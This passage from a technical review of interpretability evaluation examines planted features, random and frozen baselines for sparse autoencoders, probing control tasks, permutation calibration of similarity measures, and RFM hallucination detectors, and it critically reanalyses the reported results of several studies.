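TopK again performed best. Explained variance also ranked the four types correctly here, so it can help compare autoencoders on the same data, although a high value does not guarantee recovery of the planted features. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, however, TopK autoencoders with random, frozen parts were competitive with fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues therefore regard TopK's lead on planted features as an artefact of the simplified setup.

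They argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder, but in one respect their data may be harder than a language model's activations. The compressed sensing theorem that Levine quotes requires more dimensions than a constant times $k \ln(N/k)$, for $k$ active features out of $N$. For the planted data, $k \ln(N/k)$ is about 101, and there are 100 dimensions. The autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 latents, of which about 160 were active in the main comparison. Using these numbers for $N$ and $k$ gives about 980, well below the layer's 2,304 dimensions. This comparison is only suggestive, because nobody knows the true number of active features in Gemma. TopK's success also shows that the planted directions were learnable.

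### A network that adds on a clock

If someone has worked out a small network's algorithm, the network can provide a known answer without planted features. Lin used this approach to test whether top eigenvectors of the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) correspond to features. The first network learned to add two whole numbers modulo 29, as on a clock with 29 hours. It had 512 hidden units that square their inputs, and it trained on 70% of the 841 possible pairs. It memorised these pairs first, and its accuracy on the other pairs rose from 0 to 100% only later, between the 75th and 100th pass through the data. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

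Andrey Gromov had described the algorithm in 2023. The first layer turns the numbers $a$ and $b$ into waves such as $\cos(2\pi k a/29)$ and $\cos(2\pi k b/29)$, with frequencies $k$ from 1 to 14. Squaring a sum of two waves produces their product, and

$$2\cos u \cos v = \cos(u+v) + \cos(u-v),$$

so the second layer receives waves in $a+b$ and $a-b$. The output for each possible answer $c$ adds up waves in $a+b-c$, which all reinforce each other only when $c$ is correct.

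The features form four families, for $a$, $b$, $a+b$ and $a-b$. Each family has 14 cosines and 14 sines, so it spans 28 dimensions. The trained network's eNTK had two blocks of 56 eigenvectors each, and sharp drops in the eigenvalues separated the blocks from each other and from the rest. Lin measured the overlap between a block and a family by summing the squared dot products between their basis vectors, which gives 28 for a perfect match. The first block scored 27.54 with the $a$ family, and the second scored 26.53 with the $a+b$ family. Random vectors scored about 1.8, close to the $28 \times 56/841 \approx 1.86$ expected by chance.

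The first block's match was already present before training. The first layer's kernel contains the dot product of the two inputs, which is zero unless they share a value of $a$ or $b$. With random weights, the nonzero entries are about the same for every value, so shifting all the numbers cyclically hardly changes the kernel. The eigenvectors of any kernel with this symmetry are waves. The match therefore reflects the architecture and the complete set of number pairs, not anything the network learned.

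The second block is better evidence of learning. Its overlap with the sum waves was small at the start and rose during training, fastest around the onset of grokking. But the test can't show that the eigenvectors are waves. The 28 waves in $a+b$ span every mean-zero function of $a+b$ modulo 29, including the correct labels after centring, so a kernel that had only aligned with the labels would also get a perfect score for this family. The match with $a-b$ is more informative because the labels do not depend on $a-b$.

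Lin also trained a one-layer transformer on the same task. This network uses only a few frequencies, which depend on the random seed, so matching them is a stricter test. The main run used two frequencies, and the relevant families of waves had four dimensions each. For the attention weights and both matrices of the feed-forward block, the top five eigenvectors overlapped with the waves in $a$ and $b$ by 3.86 to 3.90 out of 4. For the output weights, the top five overlapped with the waves in $a+b$ by 3.97. Random vectors scored at most 0.16. Overlaps were lower in most of four further runs, especially one with a test accuracy of only 67%, where they ranged from 3.4 to 5.5 out of 8.

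Uncentred PCA would have found some of these matches. On the last hidden representation, it gives the same eigenvectors as the eNTK of the output weights, and Lin's formulas show that the same holds for the second feed-forward matrix and the activations it receives. Only the results for the attention weights and the first feed-forward matrix can show what the gradients add, and for these Lin compared the eNTK only with random vectors.

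### Grammar in a small language model

Lin compared the eNTK with PCA on the language model Gemma-3-270M, using 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from a collection of simple children's stories. A grammar tool labelled the next word for eight parts of speech and six other properties, such as past tense. For each of the model's 18 layers, Lin computed the top 25 eNTK eigenvectors, using one weight matrix of the feed-forward block, and the top 25 principal components of the residual stream. Lin used half of the passages to choose the best direction for each label and the other half to score that direction.

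The score is the probability that a passage with the property ranks above one without it, so a random ranking would score 0.5. The eNTK scored higher than PCA on 13 of the 14 labels, by 0.03 on average. For nouns the eNTK scored 0.994 and PCA 0.964, and for plurals 0.80 and 0.72. PCA scored higher only on the third person. In three repetitions with new passages, the eNTK scored higher on 14 of 14, 11 of 14 and 11 of 13 labels.

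These labels provide a weaker known answer than the clock network does. They describe the words correctly, but nobody knows whether Gemma represents each one as a separate feature. The comparison may also favour the eNTK because the labels describe the word the model is about to predict. The eNTK is built from gradients of that prediction, while PCA uses only the activations. An unsupervised method that looked for directions with a strong effect on the output would be a closer competitor. Lin also notes that the results are correlational, since the experiments did not change the model along any of these directions.

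### Simulated interactions

Research on interactions has used known answers for longer, because one can write down a function and generate data from it. In 2017, Tsang and colleagues tested Neural Interaction Detection on ten functions of ten variables each. They trained networks on 10,000 simulated points per function and checked whether the pairs of variables the method ranked highest were those that interact in the formula. Its average score was 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Additive Groves, which compares tree-based models with and without a given interaction, reached 0.87 but took far longer to run. Analysis of variance, a version of lasso regression and a rule-based method scored between 0.70 and 0.76.

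The comparison was not entirely fair, because Tsang and colleagues had used the same ten functions to choose part of their method. They tried six ways of combining the weights from several variables to a hidden unit, and chose taking the smallest weight because it found the most true interactions.

In this kind of test, the known answer describes the data, but a network can fit the data in another way. The version of the method with a separate small network for each variable did better on some functions where the plain network had turned separate effects into false interactions. But on a function containing $\sqrt{x_8^2 + x_9^2 + x_{10}^2}$, its score was 0.70, compared with 0.98 for the plain network, because the small networks had approximated the square root by adding three separate parabolas. The test counts the missing interactions as errors, even if the trained network hardly contained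 them.

Janizek and colleagues reduced this problem in 2020 by checking that their network had learned the function. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the labels, which were weighted sums of 20 interactions among ten variables. They ran the test with five types of interaction: products, maxima, minima, the cosine of a sum and the hyperbolic tangent of a sum. After each detection method had ranked the interactions, the researchers removed the top-ranked ones from the data, retrained the network and measured how quickly its error rose.

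Integrated Hessians beat Neural Interaction Detection and two other methods. According to the paper's main text, it outperformed every method on every type of interaction, but a figure caption makes an exception for the remaining competitor, an approximation of the Shapley interaction index.

### Which similarity measures recover known differences

The right answer is harder to establish for a similarity measure, because two networks can be alike in one respect and different in another. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) used two approaches to test 24 measures on networks for images, text and graphs.

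Grounding by design means training groups of networks that ought to differ. In one test, some groups are trained on correct labels and others on partly or completely random ones. In another, the groups differ in how reliably shortcuts in the training data give away the label. In a third, they differ in how much the training inputs are altered to make the network robust. A measure does well if it gives higher similarity scores to networks in the same group than to networks in different groups. The benchmark also tests measures within single networks, where neighbouring layers should be more similar than distant ones.

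Grounding by prediction tests a similarity measure on networks that differ only in their random seed. The measure does well if pairs with lower similarity scores also differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. The accuracy test is less convincing because two networks can make different mistakes and still be equally accurate.

No measure did best everywhere. Over all the tests, linear CKA ranked first on language, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. Measures that compare nearest neighbours did best on graphs, and one of them, the Jaccard similarity, ranked first on images. The table shows how much the results depend on the test, for the text model BERT on film reviews and the image classifier ResNet18. The columns for predictions give rank correlations, and the others give a score for how well each measure separates the groups, where 1 is perfect.

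| Measure | BERT: predictions | BERT: random labels | BERT: shortcuts | ResNet18: predictions | ResNet18: random labels | ResNet18: shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard similarity of neighbours | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear regression | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Best rotation, after rescaling | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
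| Best rotation, without rescaling | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The methods in the last two rows rotate one representation onto the other and measure the remaining distance. The only difference is that one method first rescales both representations to the same overall size. For BERT, skipping the rescaling raised the score for detecting random labels from 0.49 to 0.86, so the size of the activations must carry information about how the network was trained.

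Linear regression predicted differences in behaviour poorly here, although Yamins and Nayebi expect it to do better than CKA among networks that perform well. The result for BERT may be a poor test of their claim. The film review dataset's validation set has 872 sentences, hardly more than BERT's 768 units, so a regression can easily overfit. On the larger image classifier ResNet101, regression did better, with a correlation of 0.41 against 0.30 for CKA.

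### Measures based on diffusion

In May 2026, Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, proposed new versions of CKA and tested them on ReSi. They turn the centred Gram matrix $K_c$ of $n$ inputs into a table of probabilities,

$$P = \tfrac1n \mathbf 1 \mathbf 1^\top + \alpha K_c ,$$

with $\alpha$ small enough that no entry is negative. Every row adds up to 1, so one can read $P_{ij}$ as the probability that a random walk steps from input $i$ to input $j$. CKA computed from $P$ is the same as before, because centring removes the first term and CKA ignores the scale of the second.

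The first new measure uses several steps of the walk, which means replacing $P$ with a power $P^t$. Since the rows and columns of $K_c$ add up to zero, the two terms do not mix:

$$P^t = \tfrac1n \mathbf 1 \mathbf 1^\top + \alpha^t K_c^t .$$

Taking $t$ steps is equivalent to raising every eigenvalue of the Gram matrix to the power $t$, so this version favours high-variance components even more than ordinary CKA does. When Khandait and Gerken averaged it with ordinary CKA, the correlation with differences in accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.36 to 0.38 for ResNet18 and from 0.16 to 0.18 for ResNet101.

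The second measure multiplies the matrices $P$ of several layers and compares the products for two networks. A pattern across the inputs remains in the product only if it is strong in all the chosen layers. For BERT, multiplying layers raised CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy from −0.06 to 0.43, compared with 0.35 for the best of the 24 older measures. For SmolLM2, a larger language model, a version based on distances between inputs raised the correlation with differences in predictions from 0.57 to 0.74. But multiplying layers lowered CKA's correlation with differences in BERT's predictions from 0.48 to 0.40, and the results for graphs were mixed.

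Part of the gain may come from the choice of layers, since the older measures used only the final hidden layer. Khandait and Gerken used five layers spread across BERT for the accuracy test but only the last two for the predictions, and they chose separate sets for each image architecture as well. They say these choices worked best and don't mention using separate networks to make them. Each correlation also uses 45 pairs formed from just ten networks, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

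A separate benchmark provides some support for combining layers. It compares BERT models pretrained and fine-tuned with different random seeds, and measures their accuracy on sentences unlike those in the training data. The multi-layer version of CKA had a rank correlation of 0.41 with differences in accuracy on sentences with antonyms, while the best of three older measures reached 0.24. On sentences with numbers, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.12.

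### The assumptions built into a planted answer

Planted data can only contain structure that the researcher thought of, which is usually the structure the method assumes. Korznikov and colleagues built their activations from fixed directions that were sparse and independent, with no noise, no massive activations and no circular features such as the days of the week. These are ideal conditions for a sparse autoencoder. TopK's recovery of 99.9% shows that an autoencoder can find such directions when the activations consist of nothing else, but it is not evidence that a language model's activations have this structure.

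Failure under ideal conditions is more informative than success, but it still depends on the settings. Planting 3,200 features in 1,000 dimensions instead of 100, for example, would make the task much easier. Similarly, Janizek and colleagues generated labels from pairs of variables, the only interactions that Integrated Hessians can report, so their test couldn't show how the method handles three-way interactions.

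The clock network is less circular, because its algorithm was produced by training rather than chosen by Lin. But researchers could work out that algorithm only because the task is small and regular, and the regularity of the data alone produced half of the match. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that, when networks are grouped by their training, they cannot fully control what each one learns. Two networks in the same group may behave identically but compute their answers differently, and a measure that correctly rates them as different would then receive a lower score.

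## Controls with random weights and shuffled data

Planted features test whether a method can find structure that is present, while controls test whether it scores well even when there is nothing to find. The analyst takes real data or a real network, destroys the structure the method is meant to detect, keeps everything else the same, and reruns the method. If the score hardly falls, that structure can't have produced the original score.

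The structure that a control should destroy depends on the claim being tested. For a probe, the analyst can replace the labels with arbitrary ones. For a sparse autoencoder, the analyst can replace the network's trained weights, or parts of the autoencoder itself, with random numbers. For a similarity score, the analyst can shuffle one network's inputs so that they no longer correspond to the other's. Every control leaves some structure intact, and most disputes about controls are about how much.

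### Arbitrary labels for probes

Randomly shuffling a probe's labels is a weak control. No probe can predict shuffled labels on new examples, so the score falls to chance regardless of how the probe achieved its original accuracy. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a harder test for probes that label words with their part of speech, because such a probe might do well just by recognising each word and memorising its usual label.

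The control task gives every distinct word one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. For example, "dog" might become a preposition and "ran" a number. The tags have no linguistic meaning, but a probe can still learn them by identifying each word and memorising its tag. This also works on new sentences, as long as their words appeared in training. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

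Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 on memorising arbitrary tags, so its advantage on the real task is poor evidence of nonlinear structure in ELMo. Dropout, the usual way to regularise such probes, did not make it more selective. Linear probes also memorise a great deal. A few hundred common words make up more than half of English text, so a probe can label much of a text correctly by memorising only those.

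The case for linear probes is weaker on a harder task, predicting which other word each word depends on grammatically. The nonlinear probe scored 92.3% and a simpler bilinear one scored 89.0%, but the nonlinear probe also scored 93.0% on a control task with arbitrary rules such as "always attach this word to the first word". Hewitt and Liang still concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure, because nonlinear probes kept an advantage after tuning for selectivity.

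### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between reading a property from a representation and learning the task. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $T$ is the label, $R$ the representation, and $H$ the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A probe's average log loss is never below $H(T \mid R)$, so subtracting it from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, however complex it is, and on this view the analyst should always use the best one available.

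The same theory implies that a network's activations can't contain more information about a label than the sentence itself does. Pimentel and colleagues therefore compare the representation with a version that deliberately leaves out information, such as a vector that identifies only the word and not its context. They estimated that BERT's activations contained more information about parts of speech than such word vectors did in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical dependencies, the estimated gain was positive in all eleven languages but was at most 12%.

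Pimentel and colleagues' argument is sound if the question is how much information a representation contains. But since layers can't add information about the input, the more interesting question is often how easily a later layer could use that information. Measuring this involves limiting what the probe can compute. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that "ease of extraction" needs a formal definition. In both their results and Hewitt and Liang's, word identity alone explains most of the accuracy on parts of speech.

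A second objection is that accuracy on a control task depends on the representation as well as on what the probe learns. The representation can't contain the random tags, but it determines how easily a probe can identify each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially for all three of its probing methods when the model had random weights.

Hewitt and Liang's results show the same dependence. Their linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags from ELMo's first layer, 65.2% from its second, and 75.7% from an untrained network that received ELMo's trained word vectors. On real tags, the second layer beat the untrained network by only 0.3 points. Hewitt and Liang took the second layer's higher selectivity as a sign that its representation of grammar depends less on word identity. That is plausible, but a layer could also become more selective just by making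 words harder to identify. Selectivity is therefore better for comparing probes on one representation than for comparing representations.

Researchers still use the original control-task method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag, and Barez and colleagues devote a subsection to control tasks in their 2026 survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks. The method requires something that recurs across examples, as words do. For a property of whole prompts, such as whether a statement is true, an analyst could instead assign arbitrary labels to topics or sentence templates.

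### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several random versions, one of which had the weights from before training. In the others, they replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the token embeddings. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token got a different vector each time it appeared.

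To score each latent, a language model described the text that activated it, then used that description to judge whether the correct tokens were marked in a set of passages. Latents from randomised models scored much closer to those from trained models than to the noise control, which was near chance. Explained variance followed a similar pattern. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider in the smallest models than in larger ones.

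The randomised and trained models had different kinds of latents. In the randomised 6.9-billion-parameter models, some latents were active on a single token, such as "trainers", "papers" or "Fest". One in the trained model responded to phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of a latent's activity over distinct tokens, which is zero if the latent responds to only one token and $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$ if it responds equally to eight. The entropy rose with depth in trained models but stayed lower in randomised ones. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

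Random weights can preserve sparse structure that is already in the text. Suppose an input vector is $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions for words or other properties and $z$ has few nonzero entries. A random matrix $W$ turns it into

$$Wx = (WD)z ,$$

which has the same sparse entries along new directions. An autoencoder that finds single-word latents in a random transformer may therefore be describing its activations correctly. The mistake would be to conclude from a high score that training had created the features. In toy experiments, random nonlinear layers even seemed to make their inputs sparser, but Heap and colleagues don't claim to know which effect matters more in transformers.

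Heap and colleagues cite earlier studies that found clearer differences between trained and random models. In work from 2023, interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and in work from 2024, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is different because a useful concept such as a fork need not be sparse in the input, whereas a rare word is both sparse and meaningful. They also stress that their result concerns average scores, and that autoencoders may still capture more from trained models than from random ones.

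### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They added three baselines to the planted-feature test described earlier. The frozen decoder baseline has fixed random dictionary directions, and the encoder learns when to use them. The frozen encoder baseline reads the activations with fixed random weights, and only the encoder's thresholds and the decoder are trained. In the softly frozen decoder baseline, each dictionary direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

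The paper's abstract reports that these baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched full training on all three. The probing score is from the strictly frozen decoder and the editing score is from the softly frozen one. The interpretability score is probably also from the softly frozen decoder, for which the main text gives 0.88.

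The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The random directions were drawn either uniformly or with the same covariance as real activations.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Softly frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
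| Softly frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Softly frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform directions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder, matched covariance | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing picks the latent whose average activation differs most between examples with and without a concept, then trains a classifier on that latent alone. The autoencoder with a strictly frozen decoder keeps most of the fully trained autoencoder's lead over chance, so a good probing score doesn't show that the dictionary directions are meaningful. The frozen encoder is a stricter control, because probing uses only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder, and the frozen-decoder baseline still trains its encoder. The frozen encoder scored 0.64, which is lower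 but still well above the chance score of 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given concept by accident.

Causal editing tests whether swapping some latents changes one fact and leaves others alone. For example, if the analyst replaces selected latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at the intended change and success at preserving the rest, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The strictly frozen decoder's gain over that baseline is only about a quarter of the fully trained autoencoder's, so editing scores on this layer do separate learned directions from random ones.

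On layer 19 of the same model, all the autoencoders, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The baselines matched the fully trained autoencoders only because no autoencoder did better than leaving the model unchanged.

### How random a softly frozen decoder is

The softly frozen decoder did as well as a fully trained one on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues infer that an autoencoder can do well on this test without learning meaningful directions. They calculate that a given feature has a probability below $10^{-315}$ of lying within cosine 0.8 of any of the 73,728 random starting directions, so the decoder almost certainly can't align closely with that feature.

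That calculation rules out close alignment but not a large learned component. If $r$ is the random start, a direction at the limit of the constraint is

$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u ,$$

where training can choose $u$ to be any unit vector perpendicular to $r$. A feature direction is almost perpendicular to a typical random start, so $v$ can have a cosine of about 0.6 with it. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, random cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.02. A learned component of 0.6 is therefore nearly 30 times the typical chance value.

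Several latents can also share a learned component. If five of them include the same feature direction and have unrelated random starts, the learned parts add up while the random parts partly cancel. Their sum has a cosine of

$$\frac{5 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{(5 \times 0.6)^2 + 5 \times 0.8^2}} \approx 0.86$$

with the feature. With 160 latents active at once and 32 times as many latents as dimensions, a softly frozen autoencoder has plenty of room to do this.

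Korznikov and colleagues tightened the constraint to a cosine of 0.95, and editing scores fell only slightly. They take this as support for their conclusion, but that limit still allows a learned component of up to 0.31. With uniform starting directions, going from the 0.95 limit to fully frozen directions has a larger effect, lowering explained variance from 0.69 to 0.43 and the editing score from 0.68 to 0.56. The small learned component therefore seems to contribute substantially to both scores.

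The strictly frozen decoder baseline shows that single-latent probing is a poor test of dictionary directions. The softly frozen baseline shows that an autoencoder can edit facts well even when each direction is mostly random, which is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret latents one at a time. It doesn't show that random directions are enough. To find out what training added, one could subtract each starting direction from its trained version and check whether the remainders agree across runs with different random starts.

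Korznikov and colleagues found some evidence that ordinary training behaves similarly at first. After 5% of the training steps, one autoencoder trained this way explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its decoder directions had barely moved. They hypothesise that the encoder mainly learns to choose useful combinations from an almost random dictionary.

### In defence of autoencoders

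One defence is that a dictionary may represent features through groups of latents, which would make tests of individual latents too strict. Korznikov and colleagues reply that people label and steer latents individually, and that the baselines stayed competitive when the probe could use five latents. On layer 12, though, the fully trained dictionary scored 0.85 with five latents and the best baseline scored 0.80, a larger gap than with one latent.

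Saying that frozen autoencoders "match" fully trained ones also overstates the results. Across two models and three layers, Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons between the two for each measure, with three random seeds each. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. With only three seeds, the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons is weak evidence that the two perform equally well. Interpretability scores came from a single run, and only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing would give 0.5.

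Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of autoencoders. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure separately.

### Whether models converge as they grow

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even between language and image models, because they approach the same statistical model of reality. Gröger and colleagues argue that two effects of size inflate the evidence for this.

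The first is width. Linear CKA has a chance level that rises with the number of units, as an earlier section derived, and width also inflates the score when two networks really are related. If both have $d$ independent units, $n$ is the number of inputs and the true CKA is $c$, the same calculation gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{d + nc}{d + n} .$$

With 4,096 units and 1,024 inputs, the measured CKA is 0.80 for unrelated networks and 0.85 for networks with a true CKA of 0.25. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, even if the true value stays the same.

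The second effect comes from depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models should correspond, so researchers often compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while a 40-layer and a 24-layer model have 960. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for 144 pairs and 3.2 for 960. Neighbouring layers are similar, which weakens the effect, but deeper models still have more pairs that could score highly by chance.

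### Permutation calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct both effects by shuffling the inputs. Their procedure for two models and a set of captioned images is as follows.

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and record the highest value, $T$.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs for the second model, so that each caption is paired with an unrelated image. Use the same shuffle for all of that model's layers.
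3. Compare every pair of layers again and record the new highest value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
5. Sort the shuffled values together with $T$ and find the threshold $\tau$ that marks the top 5%. With 200 shuffles, it is the 191st of the 201 values in ascending order.
6. Report the calibrated score, $\max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$, for measures whose maximum is 1.

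For a single pair of layers in the width example, $\tau$ is about 0.80 and the observed score is 0.85. The calibrated score is $0.05/0.20 = 0.25$, which equals the true CKA.

Shuffling destroys the relationship between the models but leaves each model's width, variances and outliers intact. The analyst therefore doesn't need a formula for the chance level, and the procedure works even for measures with no known correction. Recording the highest value across layer pairs after every shuffle is essential, because when Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair separately and then took the maximum, the score still rose with depth in unrelated random data.

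The procedure assumes that any input could be exchanged with any other if the models were unrelated. For clustered data, such as several frames from each video, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricting the shuffles to preserve the cluster structure.

### Shared neighbours without shared geometry

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison behind the Platonic hypothesis with 1,024 captioned images, three families of language models and five of image models, which gave 204 model pairs. The table shows the correlation between a language model's capability ranking and its similarity to the image models. The result for best rotation comes from a smaller set of models.

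| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, the trend for neighbours barely changed, while the trends for global geometry weakened or disappeared. Debiased CKA already corrects for width, so the fall in its correlation from 0.65 to −0.01 suggests that searching over layers also contributed to the original trend. Gröger and colleagues conclude that global convergence "largely disappears" because the calibrated scores show no systematic increase with model size, although linear CKA still has a correlation of 0.45.

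After calibration, all 204 pairs of models were still more similar than expected by chance at the 5% level, on both global and local measures. However, most of the evidence that global similarity grows with capability disappeared.

CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which is sensitive to the distances between nearby inputs, showed no alignment after calibration. Larger models therefore seem to agree more on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those inputs are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They found the same pattern between language models and video models, although the trend in agreement on neighbours was clear only with the two largest video models.

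Supporters of the Platonic hypothesis can accept much of this. The nearest-neighbour measure that survived comes from Huh and colleagues' own paper, and Gröger and colleagues describe their version as a refinement rather than a refutation. Two models with the same global geometry also share neighbours, so the Aristotelian hypothesis is the weaker claim. Gröger and colleagues also caution that similarity between representations has no true scale to check against, so calibrated scores can support convergence but can't prove it.

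Two models may also share neighbours without sharing a model of reality. Suppose the images fell into topics of 20, and two models could recognise the topic but nothing finer. Each model would choose an image's 10 nearest neighbours more or less at random from the other 19 in its topic. About 53% of the neighbours would match, compared with 1% by chance. Shuffling all the captions destroys this agreement on topics, so calibration counts the agreement as real similarity. Shuffling captions only within each topic would test whether the models agree on anything more specific.

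## Kernel and interaction methods compared with linear methods

A nonlinear method can pass every control for chance and still find only what a linear probe would also find. When a nonlinear probe scores higher than a linear one, the activations may contain structure that a linear map can't capture. But the nonlinear probe may also score higher because it was tuned better, trained on more labels or given a more convenient scale for the property it predicts.

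### RFM detectors

Beaglehole and colleagues tested recursive feature machines (RFMs) on seven detection tasks. Four concern hallucinations, a language model's fluent but false statements, and use answers to questions and general replies from HaluEval, passages from FAVA, and queries from HaluEval-Wild that tend to provoke hallucinations. The other three concern harmful content (AgentHarm), toxic messages (ToxicChat) and untruthful answers (TruthGen). The activations came from Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-9B. *Science* published the study in February 2026, but the detailed results below are from the February 2025 preprint.

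The detector has two stages. First, a separate probe for each layer finds one or more directions in the activations of the last token. A second model then combines the projections onto these directions from all layers into one prediction. Either stage can be linear or an RFM, so experiments can separate the effect of the kernel from the effect of combining layers.

The table gives accuracy on the hallucination tasks for Llama-3.1-8B, with standard deviations over random data splits. The methods in the last two columns both combine the layers with a linear regression and differ only in how they find the directions.

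| Task | Linear, best layer | RFM, best layer | Linear, layers combined | RFM, layers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, answers | 92.0 ± 0.2 | 91.6 ± 0.5 | 92.9 ± 0.1 | 93.7 ± 0.3 |
| HaluEval, general replies | 78.6 ± 0.2 | 82.0 ± 0.3 | 84.0 ± 0.4 | 84.6 ± 0.5 |
| FAVA | 62.6 ± 4.6 | 63.9 ± 3.1 | 66.1 ± 3.8 | 68.4 ± 4.0 |
| HaluEval-Wild | 68.6 ± 5.7 | 70.2 ± 5.3 | 63.7 ± 8.6 | 63.7 ± 8.6 |

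On a single layer, the RFM scores 0.4 points lower than linear regression on the first task and 3.4, 1.3 and 1.6 points higher on the other three. With layers combined, it scores 0.8, 0.6 and 2.3 points higher on the first three tasks and the same on the last, HaluEval-Wild. Combining layers raises the linear score by 0.9, 5.4 and 3.5 points on the first three tasks, more than switching to the RFM on a single layer does, but lowers it by 4.9 points on HaluEval-Wild. The two combined scores for HaluEval-Wild are identical, including their error bars and F1 scores, so one of them may be a copying error.

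The differences on FAVA and HaluEval-Wild are too small to interpret. Each FAVA test set has only 100 texts and each HaluEval-Wild test set only 50, which alone produces standard deviations of about 5 and 7 points. Comparing the methods text by text would be more precise, because they probably make many of the same mistakes. The 0.8-point lead on HaluEval answers is larger than its error bars, but every split used the same training texts, so the error bars don't include variation from the choice of training texts.

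### The eleven-point gap

In these hallucination tasks, the single-layer RFM's largest lead over linear or logistic regression was on general replies, where it scored 82.0% and logistic regression scored 71.0%. Beaglehole and colleagues tuned the RFM over 30 combinations of settings and linear regression over 11 penalties, but left single-layer logistic regression at its default settings. Tuned linear regression scored 78.6%, which is 7.6 points above logistic regression and 3.4 points below the RFM.

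The logistic probe also had an F1 score of 0.244, compared with 0.669 for the RFM. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are hallucinations) and recall (the share of hallucinations that the probe flags). These scores and the accuracies imply that the logistic probe correctly flagged about 5% of all texts and the RFM about 18%. The logistic probe may have ranked the texts reasonably well but used too strict a threshold.

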